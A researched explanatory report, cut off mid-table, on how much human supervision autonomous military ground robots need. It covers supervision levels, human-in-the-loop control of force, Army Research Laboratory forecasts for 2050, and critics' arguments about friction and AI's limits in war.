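# How far human supervision of autonomous military ground systems can be reduced

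## What supervising a military ground robot involves

An unmanned ground vehicle, or ground robot, is a land vehicle with no one aboard. A person drives it remotely, or its own software drives it. Armies use ground robots to carry ammunition and food to the front, bring back the wounded, lay and clear mines and, in some cases, fight. Ukraine had bought nearly 15,000 of them by 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda (2026).

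Supervising a military ground robot still requires people to choose where it goes, watch it for trouble, recover it when it gets stuck and, if it carries a gun, decide what it may shoot at. Software can take over much more of some of these tasks than others.

### The work, link by link

Two hypothetical robots travel the same 10 km dirt track from a depot to a crossroads near the front. One carries supplies forward and comes back empty. The other carries a machine gun and stays to guard the crossroads. The Lowy Institute reports that a single Termit supply robot in one Ukrainian unit made 18 sorties in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, about five hours per sortie. A robot that took five hours to cover the 20 km round trip would be moving at walking pace.

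The work of either robot forms a chain of seven links, and a person can sit at any of them.

| Link | Supply robot | Armed robot | What a person can do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Follows the track to the drop-off point | Follows the track, then takes up a firing position | Steer throughout, or mark the route and help when the robot gets stuck |
| Sense | Scans the ground ahead | Also scans the approaches to the crossroads | Watch the video all the time, or look when an alarm sounds |
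| Identify | Separates rock, ditch and bush | Separates enemy, friendly soldier and civilian | Label everything, or only the doubtful cases |
| Decide | Detour, wait or turn back | Hold fire or shoot | Make the choice, approve it or veto it |
| Act | Drops its load | Fires | Trigger the action, or stop it |
| Report | Position, battery, delivery | Ammunition left, results of fire | Read every message, or only the exceptions |
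| Recovery | Needs a tow after bogging down | Needs a tow, fresh ammunition or a repair to the gun | Go out to the robot, or send another one |

Most of these links appear in the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), a glossary that US agencies and contractors compiled for the national standards institute, NIST. It treats autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act. Recovery is not on that list, but it belongs in the chain here because a supply robot that tips over in a ditch cannot deliver its load, and somebody has to get it out.

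People and other machines can occupy different links at the same time. In 2025 a Ukrainian Droid TW 12.7, a ground robot with a heavy machine gun, held a contested intersection for 45 days. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) describes drones overhead that detected Russian movement and passed targeting data to a remote operator. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* reports that the robot was maintained and reloaded every 48 hours, which comes to about 22 times over the mission. No soldier stood at the intersection, but an operator, mechanics and whoever ran the drones kept the gun working there.

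### From driving to full autonomy

In teleoperation, a person drives the robot continuously over a control link (a radio, satellite or cable connection), using camera pictures and other sensor data. NIST uses the term "remote control" only when the person watches the vehicle directly, as with a toy car. Direct viewing would not work at a distance of 10 km.

Software can help a teleoperator to varying degrees. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three modes. In direct teleoperation, the robot carries out the driver's commands unaltered. In safeguarded teleoperation, software can block a dangerous command. In shared control, the driver and software steer together. The paper places these modes on a continuum, and real systems often blend them.

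Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task itself while a person watches and can step in. A soldier might mark a supply robot's route on a map, start the robot and look at the video only when something seems wrong.

A fully autonomous robot completes its mission without human intervention. NIST adds "within a defined scope", which matters because someone still chooses the mission and sets its limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Ground Forces Robotics and Autonomous Systems (RAS) and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* likewise defines autonomy as the independence that humans grant a system for a given task, which they can adjust to the mission and the risk. The same robot may therefore have full autonomy on the way home but very little at the crossroads.

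For weapons, a finer set of terms describes how a person supervises each action. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, and a person can observe and intervene. If the person does nothing, perhaps because the radio has failed, a system with a human in the loop does not fire, but one with a human on the loop does. An armed robot could well drive with a human on the loop and fire only with a human in the loop.

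Whether an operator is in the loop or on the loop is partly a matter of policy. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US arms maker Anduril. It can run an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require this arrangement.

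The wide range between a driver at the controls and no supervision at all can be called "moderate supervision". In this range, people set tasks, authorise force and handle exceptions, but do not drive.

### What "less supervision" can mean

Reducing supervision can mean having fewer people per robot, fewer interventions per hour or kilometre, or fewer kinds of decision reserved for people. A reduction in one does not always bring a reduction in the others, and an argument about one is easily mistaken for an argument about another.

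The number of people per robot depends on who is counted. In NIST's scheme, a supervisor gives missions to one or more robots and follows their progress. An operator takes over a robot when it has trouble, and hands it to a mechanic if the problem is in the hardware or software. One person may fill several of these roles, or several people may share one. A unit with four supply robots, one supervisor, two mechanics and a drone pilot who scouts the track can truthfully report one supervisor for four robots, even though it has one person per robot in total.

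Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep working acceptably at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long the person can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to restore it to that level.

An intervention is any moment when a person must correct, rescue or take over from the robot. To count interventions, researchers need a more specific rule. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), an all-terrain vehicle drove itself to goals that it could not reach in a straight line or just by following a trail. The operator intervened when the vehicle was about to enter terrain it could not survive, or when it committed to a route from which it could reach the goal only by doubling back. The operator then drove it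 to a point just past the mistake while timing continued.

The five courses in that trial totalled a little over 1,500 metres, so a single intervention across all of them would mean about two every three kilometres, or six or seven on the 10 km route. If interventions occur at random and at a steady rate, even 1.5 km without one is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of up to two per kilometre. The result also depends on the rule for counting interventions. A supply robot with time to spare could double back by itself, and a count made for that purpose would leave those cases out. At the front, driving the vehicle past its mistake requires either a working control link or a soldier willing to walk out to it.

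The supervisor's workload also depends on speed: if two robots need the same number of interventions per kilometre, the faster one needs more per hour. One intervention per kilometre is four an hour at walking pace. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a small research truck that drives itself off road at 6 to 10 metres per second. At 6 metres per second, one intervention per kilometre would be more than 20 an hour, about five times as many as at walking pace.

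Kinds of decision are harder to quantify, but they can be listed. For the supply robot, they include which route to take, when to turn back and whether to drive past a stranger standing on the track. For the armed robot, they also include whether a figure is a target, whether to fire and when to stop. An army can hand some of these decisions to the robot and leave the rest to people.

If a brigade replaces the supply robot's driver with software and assigns one soldier to watch four such robots, the number of people per robot falls from one to a quarter. But interventions rise from none to perhaps several per trip. The teleoperated robot had none because its driver was already steering, and NIST defines an intervention as an unanticipated human input to behaviour that is normally autonomous. Comparing only intervention counts would therefore make the teleoperated robot appear to need less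 supervision.

The armed robot can take over more decisions without needing fewer people. Even if its software can drive the whole 10 km without a rescue, the ratio stays at one person per robot if a soldier must approve every shot and cannot follow two gun cameras at once. If the robot may instead fire without approval inside a marked area, people have given up the gravest decision on the list, but the headcount may rise because a careful commander may want a drone crew to check the area for civilians and another soldier ready to stop the gun.

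### Why land is harder than air

A drone flying between two points has mostly empty air in front of it. Aerial robots can explore faster than ground robots and "with less concern for obstacles", according to *Air-Ground Collaboration with SPOMP* (2024). The Milwaukee Independent quotes Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI Committee, as saying that navigation on the ground has "far more nuances".

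Much of the difficulty is that it is hard to tell by looking whether a vehicle can cross a stretch of ground. IEEE's *Field robots* gives the example of a tuft of grass and a rock that may appear equally tall, though the robot can drive through only the grass. DSIAC's *Perception and Navigation Algorithms for Legged Robots* lists hazards including pits, ditches, and mud, sand and snow into which a robot's feet sink. Wheels also sink into soft ground. Rana and colleagues explain that dirt and vegetation alter how much a truck's tyres slip, while rocks and ruts shift the load on its wheels, so it brakes or turns differently than its software predicted. They limit the truck's speed to about 10 metres per second, because beyond that its sensor data smear and it cannot see far enough ahead to react in time.

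Putting a human at the controls only partly solves this. Camera images from a small vehicle bouncing over rough terrain are very hard to follow, according to the National Academies' *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005). Feng and colleagues add that the driver assesses the terrain from incomplete and delayed feedback, while the robot's software uses sensor readings taken on the spot, so the two assessments of the same slope can differ.

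Radio also works less well near the ground, where hills, woods and buildings block the signal. A drone at altitude often has a line of sight to several ground robots at once and can relay messages between them, which is one reason armies pair the two. The Milwaukee Independent counts poor communications among the biggest barriers to using ground robots at scale. It describes mesh networks, in which drones, robots and ground stations relay commands to one another, as a way to withstand jamming. More computing on the robot would reduce its dependence on a link the enemy can attack, but RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that this makes the robot considerably more expensive and complex.

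Other people also use the robot's route. NIST calls them bystanders, meaning people who share the robot's surroundings and whose intent is unknown. A drone may pass high above a farmer on a tractor, but the supply robot has to get past him on the same track, and the armed robot's software or operator has to recognise that he is a farmer.

Ground robots have one advantage over aircraft, which is that they can stop. NIST observes that an aircraft can use an emergency stop only when it is already on the ground. The AlphaTruck's motor controller cuts power whenever the radio link drops. That rule is sensible on a test site, but on the way to the crossroads it would leave the vehicle stationary, where enemy drones could find it.

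RAND considers these difficulties less of an issue in support tasks such as resupply and casualty evacuation than in an infantry role. According to Ukrainska Pravda, the most complex challenge facing Ukrainian engineers is building a robot that fights even roughly as well as infantry. The supply robot and the armed robot cross the same mud, but a mistake at the "identify" link sends the supply robot on a detour, while the same mistake by the armed robot may kill someone nearby.

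In war, accidents, errors, confusion and enemy action make simple things hard, an effect the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called friction. Euromaidan Press cites a Ukrainian ground-robot commander who has seen many machines do well in controlled trials and then fail at the front, often on first use. The causes included overheating electronics and weak components.

### The question

How far can people per robot, interventions, and decisions kept for people each fall before ground robots stop doing their job or do unacceptable harm? How does the answer differ between carrying supplies and using force? Forecasters and their critics disagree about how quickly off-road software will improve, how many robots one person can manage, what a robot should do when its control link fails, how many support staff each robot needs to keep running, and whether a person must always authorise force.

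## Forecasts of ground war with moderately supervised robots

Forecasters at the US Army Research Laboratory expect robots to outnumber soldiers on the ground by the middle of the century. They argue that there would be too many robots, acting too quickly, for people to approve each step, so people would set aims and limits and let the robots work out the rest. That would mean far fewer people per robot and far fewer interventions. They mostly expect people to keep control over the use of force, but they assume this more than they argue for it.

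### The 2015 workshop

On 10 and 11 March 2015 the University of Maryland ran an invitation-only workshop for the laboratory and the Army Research Office on what a ground battle might look like in 2050. *Visualizing the Tactical Ground Battlefield in the Year 2050* (Kott, Alberts and colleagues, 2015) lists 29 participants. Ten worked at civilian universities, mostly as computer scientists or engineers. Others came from DARPA (the Pentagon's agency for advanced research), the National Security Agency, the Army Cyber Institute and the Naval Academy. Paul Scharre, who had written a report on robot swarms for a Washington think tank the year before, also attended. Judging by the affiliations, nobody came from a combat unit, a supply command or a vehicle maker. The organisers described the event in two ways, one of which was "Future Cyber Warfighting", and the report has much more on networks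 than on physical conditions on the ground.

The organisers set the battle in an area about 100 km by 100 km that included a town or city with many civilians. Both sides had advanced technology and might also fight as irregulars. Participants were not to assume that either side was the United States, because American rules of engagement might have narrowed their ideas about how an army would use its machines.

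The organisers then asked participants to imagine falling asleep in 2015 and waking in the middle of the fighting in 2050, and to describe what they would see. Two imagined sleepers from earlier periods illustrated how much can change in 35 years. One slept from 1881 to 1916 and woke among machine guns, aircraft, field telephones and long-range artillery, although at least half of what he saw would have looked familiar. The other slept from 1907 to 1942. Participants could describe a capability without explaining the technology behind it, much as somebody in 1880 could have pictured flying machines over a battlefield without knowing what would keep them up.

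This "time traveller" method stops people from simply extrapolating from today's equipment. It is much less useful for judging when a machine will become reliable, and reliability largely determines how long a person can leave a robot alone.

Two groups did the detailed work, one on seeing, communicating, understanding and deciding, the other on moving, shooting and keeping the force supplied. On the second day each group picked its key developments and explained what made each one "somewhat likely" by 2050 and what an opponent could do about it. The organisers did not ask what else might make a development fail, such as high cost or repeated breakdowns.

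In the battle the participants described, robots "greatly outnumber human fighters" and the main Army unit is a mixed team of people and robots. The robots work in teams or swarms, under rules of engagement that can change during the battle. People control them in modes ranging from total autonomy to active management, so moderate supervision is one setting among several.

The participants used the word "robot" broadly. It covered unattended ground sensors, small drones, fire-and-forget missiles, mines that crawl or jump, vehicles big enough to carry a team of soldiers, and software that moves around a computer network. A battlefield with a thousand hand-sized sensors, a hundred soldiers and three driverless trucks would therefore fulfil the forecast that robots outnumber people, so readers can infer little about ground vehicles from it.

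### From in the loop to on the loop

The argument for looser supervision goes roughly like this:

1. Sensors and robots multiply until they produce more information than people can process.
2. Software therefore takes over much of the filtering, checking and deciding, and the battle speeds up.
3. A process that has to stop for a human decision cannot keep pace. In many cases people therefore move from in the loop to on the loop.
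4. Nobody can direct so many machines one by one, so the machines have to divide up the work and keep out of each other's way. The participants called this self-organisation.
5. Commanders state what they want done and leave the method to others, an approach that armies call mission command. By 2050, the participants expected, micromanagement would be rare.

Suppose a company has 200 robots and each needs one human approval every ten minutes. A single supervisor would receive 20 requests a minute and have three seconds for each. Ten supervisors would have thirty seconds per request, which may be enough to look at a video and think. But if the other side's robots shoot within two seconds, thirty seconds is too long. Adding supervisors can fix the overload, but it doesn't make any of them decide faster. The forecasters' case for taking humans out of the loop therefore rests more on the speed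 of combat than on the volume of information.

The forecast also depends on a choice about the size and make-up of the force. The participants expected fewer humans on the battlefield as well as more robots. An army could keep its people in the loop by fielding fewer robots or more supervisors. The forecasters could best reply that an opponent who did neither could act first, and that an army cannot set the tempo of a battle by itself.

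The participants used "on the loop" more loosely than usual. The term sounds reassuring because it normally means that a person observes the machine and can intervene. In Kott and colleagues' account, people can watch the machines but can act only "after the fact or in anticipation of expected behaviors". A soldier supervising the armed robot at the crossroads could mark beforehand the areas where it must not fire, and could withdraw it after a bad shot, but could not stop the shot itself.

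The participants cited everyday software as evidence that machines could organise themselves: applications that share data with one another, programs that adapt to their users, and devices that work as soon as someone plugs them in. One participant cited a well-known video as evidence for swarms, in which small quadrotor drones play the James Bond theme on musical instruments. The drones did coordinate, but they had the laboratory to themselves and faced no jamming.

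Much of the remaining support for the participants' forecasts comes from military need. They thought automated decisions likely because armies would "critically" need them, and they said that self-organisation would be necessary with so many decision-makers in one place. This need is a decent reason to expect armies to spend money on the problem, but a weaker one to expect engineers to solve it by a given date.

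The workshop was less confident about supervision than its picture of 2050 might suggest. It concluded that managing these teams and swarms would be a critical challenge of the mid-21st century, and that success would depend on new concepts of command. David Alberts of the Institute for Defense Analyses said in his slides that he was more interested in what armies would adopt and how well they would exploit it than in what was technically possible. Another set of slides included a question, credited to Kott, about why information fusion (software that merges reports from many sensors) had perhaps fallen short of the hype of 2005 to 2010.

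### Kott's seven kinds of machine

In 2018 Alexander Kott, by then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, returned to the subject in two of the laboratory's publications. *Potential science and technology game changers for the ground warfare of 2050* (2018) is a set of projections made in 2017, and *Ground warfare in 2050* (2018) is an 18-page note. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), Kott also sorted the machines he expected between 2035 and 2050 into seven kinds. He claimed that the list covered much of what AI was likely to change in ground combat, but not that it was complete.

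| Kind of machine | Practice in 2018, according to Kott | His expectation for 2035 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground mover | Mostly teleoperated at low speed; drives itself on well-ordered roads or follows a leader on rougher ones | Moves fast through forest, mountains and rubble; plans fairly complex tasks from a soldier's general intent |
| Munition | Guided shells, fire-and-forget missiles, armed drones | Recognises moving targets in clutter; divides authorised targets among several munitions |
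| Information collector | Follows preset waypoints; people decide what to collect, when and how | Plans its own route and collection; manages its own launch, recharging and maintenance |
| Information integrator | Merges images and detects certain targets | Interprets activity across the battlefield and explains its findings to soldiers |
| Battle planner | A computerised drawing board for human planners | Plans and manages a robot-heavy battle with limited human guidance |
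| Network manager | Shows engineers the network and lets them change settings | Detects faults and rearranges the network itself |
| Cyber defender | Firewalls, intrusion alerts, scripted removal of known malware | Hunts malware on a robot's own computers, usually alone |

The ground mover is the most similar of the seven to the supply robot on the 10 km track. A soldier might tell it to keep the crossroads stocked with ammunition until Friday. The mover would then choose its routes and departure times, load and unload itself, cooperate with other machines on the way, drive off to recharge, and right itself if it tipped over. In the chain of seven links, this would remove people from nearly all the moving, sensing and routine deciding, and from part of the recovery.

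Self-recovery matters because it reduces the total number of people needed to support each robot, which better driving software alone would not do. Kott wanted information collectors, too, to handle their own maintenance so that they would burden soldiers as little as possible. But a robot that can right itself still needs someone to replace a broken axle.

Kott predicts that future battlefields will be very deadly and soldiers widely scattered, and therefore expects wide use of movers. Small groups far apart need many separate deliveries, and each delivery exposes a driver to attack. This part of the case does not depend on machines deciding faster than people, because even a slow, unintelligent supply robot would keep a driver out of danger.

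Kott wrote in 2018 that operating intelligently in such a setting was beyond the state of AI at the time. In a companion paper, *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* (2018), he judged that collaboration between ground vehicles was still largely in basic research, while military programmes were already developing collaborative behaviour for drones. AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, reports that, in his account of the laboratory's priorities, machines must anticipate enemy tricks such as hidden pits and booby traps. His undated slide presentation, *The Trajectory of Science Drives Ground Robotics*, follows the heading "A century of R&D" with "Are we there yet?" and then lists ground mobility, teaming and communications as challenges.

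In these forecasts, the largest reduction in people per robot comes from teaming. In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, Kott and Stump (2019) describe how a commander could direct a large group of robots without giving orders to any particular one. Each robot would decide at random whether to take on a task, with a probability that depends on how many robots the task needs.

Suppose a commander has 200 robots and wants 20 of them to watch a river crossing. Each robot goes with a probability of 20/200, or one in ten, so on average 20 will go. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4, so the number will usually fall between 12 and 28. The group can then adjust the probability if too many or too few turn up. If the enemy destroys 50 robots before the order, the probability for the remaining 150 rises to 20/150, and nobody has to reassign individual tasks.

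The commander gives one order whether the group contains 200 robots or 2,000, so fan-out for this kind of task could in principle become very large. The robots must communicate enough to keep a rough count of the group, and the commander gives up choosing which robots go. Losing that choice hardly matters for sensors watching a river, but it matters a lot more if some of the robots carry machine guns, because a commander who authorises force will presumably want to know which robots may use it.

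Supervision may remain difficult even when robots need fewer orders. Kott and Stump suggest that the tightest limit may be how much information people and machines can absorb, rather than how much radios can carry. They write that AI makes each machine more capable but also makes the battlefield harder to understand, because machines may act in ways that seem inexplicable to the soldiers beside them. Tressel (2018), in *ARL chief scientist*, reported that Kott told an industry conference the complexity of a future fight would leave human cognition "severely challenged".

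A supervisor with 200 machines that make their own choices may have fewer decisions to make but a poorer basis for making them, which complicates the workshop's argument that automation will relieve people of overload. Kott and Stump treat this as a research problem, not as a reason to limit the number of machines, and propose training people and machines together in realistic simulations.

### Who authorises force

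In *War of 2050*, an article about the workshop, Kott, Alberts and Wang (2015) expected every system capable of applying force to remain under human control. They stated that this forecast assumed the combatants of 2050 would obey a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Scientists had recently called for such a ban in an open letter, and Kott and his colleagues shared the scientists' concern about an arms race in AI. They added that nobody could know what position other technologically capable countries would take.

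The workshop left policy out of its scope, and its participants imagined swarms that served as "independent attack forces", so the condition that humans control the use of force comes from Kott, Alberts and Wang. The argument from tempo counts against this condition. If battle becomes too fast for people to approve how a robot moves or divides its work, it is hard to see why shooting, where a second's delay can be fatal, should be an exception. An army can still make it one on legal or moral grounds, but it would have to accept that its robots may sometimes shoot after the enemy does.

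Kott's later papers keep the same division. Kott and Stump write that with so many intelligent machines, direct human control becomes impossible or is limited to deciding whether to take a specific destructive action. This is close to moderate supervision. Kott also cites the US Department of Defense's strong constraints on autonomous weapons, though these do not require approval for each target.

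Human authorisation of a munition can work even when the radio fails, because a person approves the targets before launch. Several munitions then share those targets among themselves in flight. AFCEA describes the laboratory's research this way, with munitions flying long distances to hit targets "selected by a human in the decision loop".

Individual targets for the machine gun at the crossroads cannot be approved in advance, because nobody knows on the first day who will walk up the road on the thirtieth. The army can keep a link open so that a soldier approves each shot, or it can approve a whole class of targets in advance, such as anyone who enters a marked area. Both are arguably forms of human control, but the second leaves the robot to identify people. Kott's papers do not specify which of the two would satisfy the ban that the forecast assumes.

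### Forecasts from outside the laboratory

*Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces* (Ryan, 2018) makes a similar forecast. Mick Ryan, a major general in the Australian Army, carried out the study with the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US think tank. Its summary calls it "a near certainty" that by the middle of the century ground forces will employ "tens of thousands of robots" and AI will shape the decisions of human commanders.

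The forecast number of robots already looks cautious. Ukraine alone had bought nearly 15,000 ground robots by 2025, though it will not have had all of them in service at once. But an army can own tens of thousands of robots and still assign a driver to each, so the forecast could come true without any reduction in supervision.

Ryan's more distinctive contribution is to ask what armies would have to change. He wanted detailed analysis of personnel, training, education, doctrine, maintenance and infrastructure, over the following five years and out to 2030. This would include the mechanics, depots and instructors that a count of supervisors leaves out. The 2015 workshop had excluded current programmes, requirements and budgets.

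A study quoted in *Building a Future* (2017), a Strategy Bridge essay on military organisation, is similarly confident. It takes a future full of autonomous robots for granted and leaves open only "when and in what form". The US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) was more guarded. Its 2019 outlook, Pamphlet 525-92, describes changing conditions so that the Army can examine its assumptions about warfare, force structure and capabilities, and states that it does not seek to predict the future.

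Kott also co-wrote *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018), which assesses forecasts from the 1990s, including one that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout.

### Enemy attacks and the workshop's answers

The forecasters expected the enemy to fight back by jamming radio links, feeding robots false information, taking control of them, attacking their power supplies and shooting at them. For each development, they listed ways to defeat it and ways to overcome those countermeasures. They also rejected the idea that anyone would have perfect information by 2050.

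The participants proposed countering jamming by giving robots several means of communication, since an enemy would find it hard to block all of them at once. They also wanted decentralised command, so that robots would need to communicate less. To counter spoofing, robots would check the identity of whoever sent an order by biological or behavioural signs. An enemy might also try to undermine the controller's trust in the robot or the robot's acceptance of orders. To counter this, the participants proposed "forensic introspection", which seems to mean examining a robot's behaviour for signs of tampering.

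The participants acknowledged that building security features into the hardware would make a robot harder to hack but might also stop it adapting when the enemy found a new method. One proposed defence against gunfire and energy weapons, surrounding valuable robots with a force field, relies on technology that may never exist. The participants also suggested giving human controllers an override in case a robot was hacked. That would help only if the controller could still communicate with the robot, and the participants had already named jamming as an obvious form of attack. As a last resort, commanders would need plans for fighting on after losing their robot formations.

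The exchange usually stops after the third move, with the defender's answer. The participants did not estimate how often that answer would work, although supervision depends on it. One proposal, for example, was to use several means of communication. If a robot has three, and the enemy blocks each of them half the time, independently of the others, the robot is cut off one-eighth of the time. If a single jammer blocks all three together, the robot is cut off half the time. A supervisor could perhaps accept losing contact with a supply robot one-eighth of the time, but if contact were lost half the time, the robot would need to be able to finish most trips alone.

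### Which assumptions the forecasters argued for

The forecasts from the workshop depend on at least eight assumptions. Participants gave reasons for some and simply took others as given.

| Assumption | Status | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the force to the battlefield is no obstacle | Stipulated | One of the two groups took it as given |
| Computing power is no obstacle | Mostly stipulated | Participants expected growth to continue fast enough |
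| Electrical power is no obstacle | Argued, thinly | Heavy research on batteries and other sources; hopes for mobile nuclear and wireless power |
| Robots are robustly networked | Mostly stipulated | Several means of communication would make jamming harder |
| Swarm methods work for large numbers | Argued, thinly | A belief that swarm behaviour scales up; small robots are fairly easy to make |
| People come to accept automated decisions | Argued | People already rely on them in daily life, and machines can decide better under stress or time pressure |
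| People keep control of force | Stipulated | Combatants obey a ban; added in *War of 2050* |
| Policy and budgets do not get in the way | Left out of scope | The organisers wanted to avoid diversions and keep the discussion unclassified |

The argument about acceptance is the most developed of these, but its weakness is that letting software choose a route to work may do little to prepare people for trusting a robot to tell a farmer from an attacker. Commuters can see fairly soon whether the software chose well, and a mistake delays them by a few minutes, whereas a soldier may learn of the robot's mistake only after someone has died.

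By 2019 Kott himself had moved away from three of the assumptions. In 2018 he listed electrical power and computing power among the constraints on battlefield AI, and ruled out sending the computation to a large remote computer because the enemy would interfere with the link. Kott and Stump expected limited electrical power to remain a driving factor despite future advances. The robots in *War of 2050* are "robustly networked", whereas the 2018 paper on cyber defence assumes a vehicle whose contact with the rest of the force is "limited and intermittent at best".

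Poor communication links strengthen the case for letting a robot drive itself, because nobody can teleoperate it reliably. But people need the same links to watch the robot or approve a shot. Kott writes that human control of the software that defends a vehicle's computers will often be impossible, so the software must act alone. He accepts the risk that it may break friendly systems, weighing this against the death or destruction the enemy might cause if it did nothing, but he does not give weapons the same permission to act alone.

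The forecasts cover ordinary terrain even less than communications. The participants considered obstacles that an enemy might put in a robot's way, and suggested using robots that move in different ways to get past them. They said little about ordinary obstacles such as wet clay, ruts and fallen trees. Kott's ground mover would cross all of these at speed, but he presents this as a requirement for engineers to meet and does not estimate how often the vehicle would get stuck.

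The workshop report gives no failure rates or staffing figures, so readers cannot calculate from it how many robots one person would supervise or how often that person would have to step in. The discussion of movement and firepower came closest, opening with a question about whether one person might handle several tanks, but the participants did not give a number.

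## The critics: friction, communication limits and failure

Critics of these forecasts argue that robots will keep failing and will still need many people to support them. Some argue that no technology will rid war of friction. Others argue that AI depends on conditions that battlefields rarely offer, that robots create about as much work as they save, or that one software fault could make a whole fleet malfunction. Most of these critics write about military technology in general, so their arguments apply only indirectly to the supply robot and the armed robot.

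### Why friction may persist

Clausewitz's earliest known use of the word "friction" in its military sense comes from a letter to his future wife, dated 29 September 1806. Less than three weeks later, France defeated Prussia at Jena and Auerstädt. Almost two centuries on, some American officers expected sensors and computers to let commanders "see and understand everything on a battlefield". Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, disputes this. Barry Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, argues roughly as follows:

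1. Friction has recurred in wars from the Greek city-states to Afghanistan, through every change of weapons.
2. Even well-equipped winners suffer from it. In the 1991 Gulf War, the winning side met impediments about as serious as those the Germans met when they conquered France in 1940.
3. Soldiers, armies and states all adapt to one another as they fight, so friction is part of the structure of combat.
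4. Technology is therefore unlikely to eliminate friction from future wars.

The comparison between 1940 and 1991 is striking because half a century of new technology separates the two campaigns. But there is no agreed unit for friction. After Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, asked whether friction had been declining, Watts added two candidate measures, the time each side takes to decide and the number of workable options it has. An engineer could not use either measure to work out how often a robot will get stuck.

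The amount of friction matters more for supervision than whether friction ever disappears. Suppose a robot's supply trip has seven steps that must all go right, and each goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The robot will need help on about 30 trips in 100. Raising the success rate of each step to 99% would not eliminate friction, but it would reduce that number to about 7.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, thinks new weapons change battles less than people expect. According to a summary by SIWPS, his institute there, he argues that how forces use a technology often matters more than the technology itself, and that both sides in Ukraine adapted in ways that sharply reduced the effect of new equipment. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he accepts that armies must keep changing but finds the case for dramatic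 transformation weak. According to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, he had earlier listed six inventions that military thinkers expected to change war more than they did: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb.

Some of those inventions still changed war a great deal, including the machine gun and the aeroplane, which the 2015 workshop's imaginary sleeper found in 1916. Biddle's argument is also mostly about the results of battles, and two armies could fight to the same stalemate whether soldiers or robots carried the ammunition. His article on Ukraine dates from August 2023, before most of the country's ground robots arrived. War Room (2026), a more recent commentary from the US Army War College, similarly argues that small drones have not changed strategic outcomes, that countermeasures are blunting their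 attacks and that the drones still depend on human oversight.

Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, suggests why forecasts tend to be too optimistic. In the Texas National Security Review's *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), he writes that nobody has a new technology yet, so its supporters can describe it in a way "that glosses over difficulties". Kott's description of a ground mover that crosses forest and rubble at speed is a fairly good example, because it gives no failure rate.

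Forecasters can answer that friction also degrades crewed units. Drivers get lost, fall asleep and bog their trucks down in the same mud. A robot therefore only has to do better than the crewed vehicle it replaces, or do about as well with fewer deaths. This is compatible with Watts's own working hypothesis that a technological advantage gives its owner more options or leaves the opponent with fewer. A commander who would never send two soldiers down a track where three trips in ten fail might send a robot.

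The forecasters can also point to the workshop's list of countermeasures to enemy attacks, though nobody estimated how often they would work. Gardner (2024) takes a middle position in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, where new technologies seem to reduce some kinds of friction, amplify others and perhaps introduce new ones. For example, a supply robot does not get tired or frightened, but it can lose its signal or receive a faulty software update.

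Friction can be a reason for more supervision or less, depending on what is most likely to fail first. A radio that is likely to fail is a reason to build robots that can operate without contact, while likely errors in the robots' judgment of terrain or people are a reason to keep a human monitoring them.

### Scarce data and disputed judgment

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, divide a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action. In their account, AI does well at prediction, which means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a rock. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much. In Lindsay's example, software can forecast rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

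In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay apply the standard economic idea that when bread gets cheaper, people want more butter. In the same way, good data and clear judgment become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier. In war, reliable data tends to be scarce and people tend to dispute aims and limits, so they conclude that AI will make people more important to military power. Goldfarb and Lindsay reach the same conclusion in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) and expect conflicts fought with AI to involve a lot of uncertainty and controversy.

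They apply this more to some tasks than to others. They expect many tasks in logistics and administration to be fully automated, because data are plentiful and the goal is clear. Strategy and command have neither, so people keep the advantage. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgments, which suits people and machines working together. Automation is risky when the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a machine will carry out its instructions despite the poor data and may fire at the wrong people. An armed robot ordered to shoot any enemy in a marked area is in roughly that position.

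In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) takes eight conditions that favour automation from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and finds most of them very hard to meet in wartime. The conditions seem easier to meet for the supply robot's drive.

| Condition that favours automation | Lindsay's view of war | The supply robot on its track |
|---|---|---|
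| Defined inputs lead to defined outputs | Rarely true; too many factors interact | Partly true; grass may hide a rock |
| Many recorded examples | Each war has unique episodes, and exercises cover only some of them | Every recorded trip adds examples |
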